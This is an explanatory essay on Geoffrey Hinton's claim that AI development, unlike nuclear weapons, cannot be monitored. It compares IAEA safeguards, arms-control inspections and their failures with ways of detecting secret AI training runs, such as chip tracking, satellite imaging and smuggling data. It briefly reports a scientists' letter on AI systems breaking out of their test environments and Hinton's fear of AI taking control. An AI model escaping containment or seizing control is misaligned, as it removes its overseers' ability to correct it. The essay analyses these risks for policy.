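# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI development, unlike nuclear weapons, cannot be monitored

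## What Hinton said and how he has restated it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data, underlies modern artificial intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. He left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and has spent much of his retirement warning that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and take control from them.

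On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton doubted that governments could regulate AI worldwide. His reason was that secret work on AI, unlike work on nuclear weapons, would go unseen. The claim bears on most proposals for an international agreement to slow, limit or halt AI development, because a government that restrains its own companies will want some assurance that its rivals are doing the same. Getting that assurance requires both monitoring and verification. Monitoring means gathering information about what a company or country is doing, with or without its consent, for example by photographing a building from a satellite. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule, such as whether the building breaches a treaty. Hinton uses both words without distinguishing them, but the difference matters because a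 government can collect a great deal of information and still be unable to tell whether anyone has broken a rule.

### The 2023 passage and its retellings

The reporter, Cade Metz, had interviewed Hinton the week before at his home in Toronto. The passage comes near the end of the article, after Hinton's worries about false images, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Metz wrote that Hinton expected the contest between Google, Microsoft and others to spread across the world, and that it "will not stop without some sort of global regulation". In the next paragraph Hinton doubts that such regulation is possible. AI differs from nuclear weapons, in this account, because outsiders have "no way of knowing" whether a company or a government is secretly "working on the technology". Metz added that the "best hope" was for top scientists from around the world to work together on methods of control. All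 of this is Metz's paraphrase. The passage quotes Hinton directly only afterward, when he says that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

Metz reports Hinton's nuclear comparison without quoting him directly. "No way of knowing" may be Hinton's own phrase, or Metz may have compressed a longer, more careful statement.

Hinton's recorded words from the following day are milder than the claim in the newspaper. Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked him whether people should simply pull the plug, and Hinton replied that he did not think anyone could stop the progress. He had not signed the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked for a six-month moratorium on new systems, because Chinese developers would carry on if American ones stopped. "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it,"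 he added. The difference matters because money and research might make checking easier if it is very hard, but would be wasted if there is no way of knowing.

Bove (2023) changed the claim again a week after the interview, writing in the *Fortune* article *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* that Hinton thought it much easier to develop AI behind closed doors than to create nuclear weapons. Metz had reported a claim about what outsiders can know, and Bove turned it into a comparison of how easily AI and nuclear weapons can be built in private. The ideas are related, but a project might be easy to start in private and still leave traces that a determined observer could find.

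Metz's article does not use the words "only hope" either, about regulation or about collaboration among scientists. In Metz's account, the race would not stop without regulation, and collaboration was the "best hope" if regulation proved impossible. Anyone who remembers "only hope" in the passage has probably combined it with other remarks. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* quotes Hinton as saying "My one hope" about the United States and China recognising their common danger and cooperating. In 2025 he did say "our only hope", about building benevolent AI.

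Hinton had already raised cooperation between China and the United States in the CNN interview, a few minutes after his remark about verification. He thought agreement would be very hard to reach on some uses of AI, such as fighting wars with robots, but was more hopeful about the danger of AI taking over. "If there is a nuclear war, we all lose," he said, and he argued that the same would be true of a takeover, so the two countries should be able to agree on preventing one. Bennett and Cuevas, in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, recorded him making the same case later that week on the PBS NewsHour, where he said that countries had worked together to make a global nuclear war less likely and could do so again.

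Within two days, Hinton had used nuclear weapons to argue in opposite directions. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of agreement. In 2023 he was pessimistic about an agreement to halt AI development. A government that cheats on a halt may gain a lead over those that comply, so the others need to watch it. He was optimistic about an agreement to prevent loss of control. A government that loses control of its own AI gains nothing, so it has a reason to avoid that outcome whether or not anybody is watching.

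### The fuller version of July 2025

Hinton gave his fullest account of the monitoring problem on the One Decision podcast, in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). Sir Richard Dearlove, a co-host and former head of the British intelligence service MI6, recalled the strategic arms limitation talks of the Cold War and suggested that Hinton's argument pointed towards a global disarmament treaty. Hinton answered that he did not think it could be done, and gave two reasons.

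Hinton first said that the biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is mostly very good. It will improve healthcare and education and make nearly every industry more efficient, he said, whereas "nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up". The one exception he mentioned was a failed attempt to use atom bombs for fracking in Colorado. He argued that too many people want AI's benefits for anyone to stop its development. He then added that AI is also "much, much harder to monitor", as he told Dearlove. Seeing what others were developing would require access to every server they use, he said, and "they're not gonna give you that" because anyone with access could "see everything".

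That last step depends on how companies make AI models. A developer produces a model through a training run, a computation that uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This work runs on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs, and the most capable models need very large numbers of them. The chips sit in servers inside data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and network connections. The computing power a run uses is called compute, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. An outside observer may know that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks the same from outside. To tell which is happening, an inspector would want to look at the machines themselves, which also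 hold the finished models, the code that trained them and customers' data. Hinton did not list what "everything" included, but a company would regard most of that as its most valuable property, and a government might have military work on the same hardware.

In 2023 Hinton's concern was that AI work could be done in secret. His 2025 argument is new because it applies even when everyone knows where the data centre is and who owns it, but it depends on a prediction that owners will refuse inspection. Whether they would refuse depends on what the inspection reveals, and Hinton's reason for expecting refusal would not apply to a method that showed an inspector only whether the owner was following the rule.

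Hinton made the usefulness argument before the podcast. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), broadcast eight days after the *New York Times* article, he called the proposed six-month pause "completely unrealistic" because people would keep developing AI for uses such as reading medical scans, designing materials for solar cells and predicting floods. He roughly estimated that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI and 1 per cent into its dangers, and instead of a pause he wanted something closer to an even split. Early in 2024, at a Toronto event covered in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he still said "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down".

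This is a strong reason to think nobody will abolish AI, but a much weaker reason to think nobody could limit it. Hospitals can use software that reads scans without anyone building a machine more intelligent than its makers, so a treaty might allow the first and forbid the second. The contrast with nuclear weapons is also weaker than Hinton made it sound. AI is more comparable to nuclear technology as a whole, which also generates electricity, and inspectors have spent decades checking that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs.

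Hinton proposed shared research instead of a treaty. Scientists do not know how to make an AI that does not want to get rid of people, and he argued that all countries could work on the problem together, as the Soviet Union and the United States did to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. Those with the most resources would then build very powerful benevolent systems to control the malicious ones made by "bad actors". Because the plan assumes that some dangerous projects will go ahead, it depends less on monitoring than a halt would. He returned to the idea in December 2025 on the programme of GZERO Media (2025), where he proposed giving AI something like "maternal instincts" towards people and said that rival governments' interests coincide in this area.

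Some need for checking remains, though. If Chinese and American scientists together found a way to make AI benevolent, but using it made a system slower to build or less capable, each government would want to know whether the other was really using it. Each would again be unable to see inside the other's data centres.

Hinton treated autonomous weapons separately. He told Dearlove that the large arms suppliers were all developing them and that nothing would stop this. His "one hope" here was for a treaty after armies had used such weapons and seen the results, as happened with chemical weapons after the First World War, when countries reached the position "I'm willing not to do it if you won't do it". He thought that arrangement had worked. The precedent is encouraging but of limited use for monitoring AI development, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons but not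 developing or stockpiling them, and use on a battlefield is much easier to notice than research in a laboratory.

### What he has signed and said around it

The statements Hinton has signed suggest a more hopeful view of verification than his interviews do. He belongs to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists him as a signatory of the statement the group issued in Venice in September 2024, ten months before the podcast. Gardels printed its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories asked for international funds to develop verification methods that protect privacy. At first these methods would let a state check a developer's test results and safety measures. Later they might let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of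 large training runs, through independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories added that trusted verification had made international agreements possible before, despite geopolitical tension, and could do so again.

Hinton's signature on the Venice statement is hard to reconcile with his podcast remark that "they're not gonna give you that". Timing may partly explain the difference, since the statement describes methods that scientists have yet to develop and the remark describes what owners would allow now. A signature on a group's text is also weaker evidence of his views than his unscripted answer to a question. Still, he would have had little reason to sign if he were certain that nobody could ever monitor AI.

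According to The Verge Today, Hinton also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its supporters asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". In October, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, he signed an open letter in favour of prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Three months earlier he had told Dearlove that there was no chance of stopping AI. The two positions are consistent only if he distinguishes AI in general from the most powerful systems, and he does not make that distinction in his usefulness argument.

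By September 2026 he was also backing a slowdown. In an interview with ABC Radio in Australia, he described a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as sensible (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Amodei had just published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Hinton said that nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before finding out. This is a clear change from what he said in Toronto in 2024. But the reason he gave was the size of the risk, which has no bearing on whether one country could tell that another had slowed down.

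His other proposals that autumn concern developers who are already known. In a podcast interview of 6 October, which Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers, he repeated that AI will not stop and argued for approval modelled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration, under which a company would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. A week later he was one of more than 400 signatories of a scientists' letter on containment failures, cases in which an AI system breaks out of the environment where its developer is testing it. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that they want an international body to set standards for containment, receive a report of every failure and eventually make the reports public. Neither proposal answers the doubt Hinton raised in 2023, because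 a laboratory working in secret would not report its failures or submit its products for approval. He does not appear to have returned publicly to the question of monitoring since the One Decision interview, apart from signing a text that includes the word "verifiable".

### The argument in four premises

Put together from the 2023 and 2025 versions, Hinton's case runs as follows.

1. Outsiders can monitor work on nuclear weapons.
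2. Outsiders cannot detect AI work that a company or country carries out in secret.
3. Outsiders cannot inspect AI work they know about on terms its owners would accept. (Hinton added this in 2025; it is not in the *New York Times* article.)
4. Without monitoring, no agreement to halt AI development will hold.

The conclusion is that an agreement to halt AI development will not hold. Hinton never laid the argument out like this or stated its last premise. He came closest to stating that premise on CNN, when he said that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped.

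Hinton's argument does not strictly need the claim about nuclear weapons, since AI might be impossible to monitor even if nuclear weapons were too. The claim sets a standard for monitoring, but that standard can be used against him. If nuclear monitoring has often missed things and the treaties have survived anyway, then an agreement can survive without complete knowledge, and the fourth premise is too strong.

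Hinton's claims about secret work and about inspection concern different ways of cheating, so anyone who argues that a halt could be verified has to answer both, at least well enough that cheating looks risky. Even if spies and satellites could find every large data centre, a government could train a forbidden model in one that everyone knows about. Perfect inspections of known sites would help little if a second set of chips were running somewhere else.

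The strength of Hinton's claim also depends on what "working on the technology" means. If it includes two researchers with a new idea and a laptop, the claim is close to undeniable, because no inspectorate will ever find them. But the remark that Metz quoted directly was about scaling up, which in 2023 meant longer training runs on more chips. The claim is much more open to dispute for such runs, because they need buildings, electricity and hardware that only a few companies can make.

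## How nuclear weapons are monitored and where monitoring has failed

Nuclear inspectors track material because they cannot detect all work on weapons. A physicist can study a bomb design on an office computer without their knowledge, so Hinton's comparison is not literally correct in assuming that outsiders can tell who is working on nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), published the month before Hinton's interview, calls obtaining this material the hardest step in making a weapon. Design and assembly are relatively simple. If inspectors can account for all of a country's uranium and plutonium, they know it has not built a bomb, whatever research its physicists have done.

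### Safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five states as having nuclear weapons and committed its other members never to acquire them. Those members must accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

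Monitoring starts when a state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites. The operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what stays. A government that lies has to lie in detail, and Baker points out that detailed lies are easier to disprove.

Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count containers, tip them to feel their weight, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Between visits, cameras and tamper-indicating seals show whether anyone has touched the stored material. Inspectors also check each building against the floor plan its owner supplied.

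Inspectors do not need to measure everything precisely. Suppose someone has taken a little plutonium from ten of the 100 cans in a store. An inspector who carefully measures 20 cans chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the thief has emptied a single can instead, the same sample has only a 20 per cent chance of including it, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks on many more cans. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts it estimates one bomb requires. Some critics think a bomb could need between an eighth and a half as much.

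In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites. Its verification budget in 2022 was roughly $150 million, very little for a global inspectorate.

The search for undeclared sites is less systematic. The IAEA studies satellite images and other open sources, but Baker concludes that it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and can watch the trade in specialised equipment. In states that have accepted an agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can follow up a tip by asking to visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wiping surfaces with a cloth to collect particles of nuclear material. Even with this access, the IAEA can take years to reach a conclusion. The EU noted in 2026 that the IAEA had reached its "broader conclusion", that all of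 a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol.

### Missile factories and test explosions

The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept these safeguards on their weapons programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed to limit missiles and bombers, and at first they checked each other only from outside, using their own satellites, radar and other "national technical means". The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It also put American inspectors on Soviet soil, outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, that had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a similar-looking but permitted long-range missile, the SS-25.

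The Americans arrived in 1988 and stayed, under this treaty and then a later one, until 2009. Soviet inspectors lived outside a factory in Utah on similar terms. Baker describes how up to 30 monitors watched the perimeter without entering the plant. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through designated gates, where the monitors measured it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. They could detect a banned missile leaving while learning little about how the factory built the permitted ones. This is a counterexample to Hinton's assumption that an inspector must "see everything", although the negotiators of the 2010 New START treaty dropped factory monitoring, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

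The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the treaties with extensive inspections concerns the INF Treaty. In 2014, after the treaty's inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring had been adequate.

To detect nuclear tests, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from a separate network of seismic stations, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors, and detectors that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of a planned 321 stations were certified at the end of 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but only after the country had built the weapon. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* records that more than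 20 seismic stations registered the first test, on 9 October 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent operational. Two weeks later, a station 7,500 km away in Yellowknife, Canada, found traces of radioactive xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. More than 100 facilities registered the last test, in September 2017.

The CTBT is not in force. It opened for signature in 1996 and needs ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced the 179th ratification in July 2026, but Tonga is not one of the 44 states. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the United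 States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

The legal gap matters in practice because inspectors can visit a suspected test site under the treaty only once it has entered into force. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, in Arms Control Today, reports that they put its magnitude at about 2.75. China called the accusation groundless. The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026) said that month that it can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and that these events were far below that level. An outside expert told NPR (2026) that nobody could yet confirm or deny a test.

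### What inspectors missed in Iraq and Iran

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, but it ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those facilities. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave them far wider access. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons.

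The inspectors had done roughly what their agreements required, but negotiators had designed those agreements around declared material. Experts whom Baker cites suggest the negotiators did so because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries could not build them, and knew that governments would object to inspectors with far-reaching access.

After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. In 1992 it also began requiring states to report new facilities earlier. States had normally needed to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but the new rule requires it as soon as the government decides to build. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, but states could choose whether to accept it.

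Iran had accepted neither change by August 2002, when an exiled opposition group publicly described a secret site at Natanz, where Iran was building a large uranium enrichment plant. American intelligence probably already knew about it. Iran agreed to the new reporting rule in 2003 and applied the Additional Protocol from December of that year until February 2006. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old reporting rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not make that change on its own. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that the plant had been discovered.

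These cases weaken the premise that nuclear weapons can be monitored if monitoring means inspection, since routine inspections found neither Iraq's programme nor Iran's plants. The premise is stronger if monitoring includes spying, because outsiders knew about Natanz and Fordow before either had enriched any uranium. Baker finds that the strongest version of each nuclear monitoring system has had no known major failure, and that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the strongest systems have rarely been tested. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, and no record would include a programme that was never detected.

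### Restraint without verification

An agreement might restrain AI development even if Hinton is right that nobody can monitor it. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, but it had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections lapsed. Baker reports that it still expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain.

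Biological weapons show how a ban can fail without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits their development but has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and appears to have kept its word without outside verification.

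The two governments acted differently because they expected different gains from biological weapons. The US government doubted that the weapons added much to its nuclear arsenal, while the Soviet government valued them enough to cheat. A government that cheated on an AI halt could also expect to gain, so Hinton's fourth premise is reasonable for the agreement he had in mind, though too strong as a general rule.

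Strong inspection powers are not enough either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. When last reported, no member had ever demanded one, despite accusations of serious violations by Syria and Russia. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and clear a country that is cheating, or that a request would expose their intelligence sources. In North Korea, IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but years of diplomacy failed to stop its weapons program. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

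### How long it took to build

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its first safeguards system covered only research reactors. Over the following decade the agency extended its checks to all declared facilities, but it began a serious search for undeclared ones only in the 1990s. American and Soviet inspection also grew slowly. Fearing espionage, the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the arms talks that ended in 1972, but it accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and long-range missiles in 1991.

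Baker therefore recommends that governments develop secret-protecting inspection methods before they need them, and that they start with a limited system whose powers are easy to extend. The IAEA's history supports the second recommendation well, since changes that a majority vote could approve spread faster than those that every state had to ratify. Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules for AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, but not about AI research in general. Baker also notes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to push governments towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq's near success to make them strengthen safeguards. AI may not allow several decades to recover from such a scare.

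### What makes a technology easy to monitor

Nuclear monitoring has depended on five things: scarce material, large plants, physical traces, countable objects and governments that consent to inspectors. Weapons material is scarce because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium comes almost entirely from reactors, so a state has to produce what it needs. That has usually required large plants, which satellites can see. Modern centrifuges have made plants harder to spot. Iran, for example, fitted a hall for about 3,000 of them inside the mountain at Fordow.

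Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of man-made uranium at all of them. Missiles and bombers are easy to count, often with only a tape measure. Under New START, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI chips might share some of these properties, but the software that runs on them has no obvious nuclear equivalent.

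Inspections depend on a government's consent, which it can withdraw. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and its cooperation largely collapsed after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing more than ten times the uranium-235 that the agency counts as enough for one bomb. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could no longer give the size or location of the stockpile, and that its inspectors had been able to enter only one declared site, the Bushehr power station, during the reporting period. In November it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect,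 according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA can still use satellite images to observe Iran's nuclear sites. Early in 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to go in and check the material, and Iran replied that the site had been the target of illegal attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

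## Whether a secret AI project could be found

Whether outsiders could find a secret AI project depends mostly on how many chips it uses. They would probably notice 100,000 chips running in one place but not a few hundred. Hinton's 2023 claim is therefore too strong for the largest projects but reasonable for small ones, which can do more each year.

People who think large AI projects can be detected start with the chips, which are to AI roughly what enriched uranium and plutonium are to bombs. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, argues that the most advanced AI requires huge amounts of compute. Compute is also easier to observe than data or algorithms, and a government can withhold it because chips are physical objects and, unlike code, can't be copied. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one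 Nvidia H100.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need, and three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these plants could count the chips as they came off the line and follow each one to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this would keep new chips out of hidden projects, because governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. But they consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

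Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is roughly the most that someone could be hiding, and most of those chips may be in ordinary use by owners nobody has identified.

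A chip's owner may also be known when its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres, which covers only large ones, accounted for 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI compiled these figures from public sources and had no power to demand information, so a treaty that obliged owners to declare their chips should do considerably better.

### Looking for the buildings

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but removing the heat takes cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

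Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. Their evidence includes a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for a precise limit, as they acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites.

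Private organisations already do some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and other public records to track data centre construction in the United States, while the firm SemiAnalysis sells similar information to companies. However, most of the owners they watch have no reason to hide, and a government breaking a treaty would not publish its building permits.

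Satellites are one of several ways to monitor a country without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods of checking compliance, five of which are national technical means, which don't require the suspected country's consent.

| Method | What it can pick up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images, including infrared | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Underground sites and concealed cooling |
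| Whistleblowers | Work with no outward sign | Small teams under strict secrecy |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy, steady use of electricity | Sites that mask their demand or sit beside a power station |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and equipment | Chips made at home, and older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Purchases through shell companies |

Wasil and colleagues hope that each method will catch what another misses. A project that hides its heat still has to obtain chips and employ people who know how to train a large model, and any of those people might talk. The survey suggests paying informants, as the American securities regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think human sources could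 be used within a year, from spies to interviews by international inspectors.

The gaps may overlap more than this suggests, because a government that cheats controls its own customs service and can pressure its banks and electricity companies. Wasil and colleagues accept that the five methods are limited against a concerted attempt to hide a project. Even accurate electricity data is ambiguous, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from an AI data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts.

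Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. They think a state might be able to power a large site covertly, because some naval reactors produce power on that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. An agreement does not need complete certainty, as the nuclear record shows, but a government deciding whether to halt its own programme would want to know how likely a hidden site is to be found.

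### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real project. Suppose a government secretly carries out a training run of 10^26 operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. It allows 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Dividing the size of the run by what one chip can do in that time gives the number of chips:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

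At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts.

This run would be large but probably a little smaller than today's biggest. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations, and according to the UN brief, frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that pace has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use two to three times 10^26 operations. The site would draw about 40 megawatts, which is less than a third of what 100,000 H100s draw but four times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Somebody would probably find it unless its operators made a serious effort to hide it.

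If better training methods produced an equally capable and equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute, the government would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. The site would then fall below the 10-megawatt line, in a range where the world has thousands of ordinary data centres.

It is uncertain how quickly such a reduction might come. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a finished model, which also falls when chips become cheaper or companies compete harder for customers, so it does not measure how fast the compute needed for training is falling. But it does show that abilities do not stay expensive for long. A treaty that fixed its limit at 10^26 operations would therefore cover fewer and fewer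 of the abilities it was meant to prevent.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The results are the best available evidence of how well governments can track chips in practice, and they support Hinton's claim.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the restrictions. Its median estimate was that 140,000 chips had reached China illegally in 2024, and its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median is almost five times the number in the worked example. The width of the range matters as much, because it means that nobody outside the trade knew the figure to within a factor of ten.

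Kondi (2026) documented some of the routes in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS. Using Chinese government records, Kondi identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi says these counts almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that the documents mention by name.

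On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts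 to inspect shipments. A foreign inspectorate would also struggle to trace such hardware if its manufacturer cannot establish where billions of dollars' worth of it went.

The Chinese state may also be helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, summarises a *New York Times* report that China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to do this.

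Still, export controls are in one way harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China never agreed to them and has strong reasons to want them to fail. If China signed a treaty, its own police and customs officers would have a duty to look for missing chips. That would help against companies and smugglers acting on their own, but it would not help much if the government itself cheated.

### How much a government could hide

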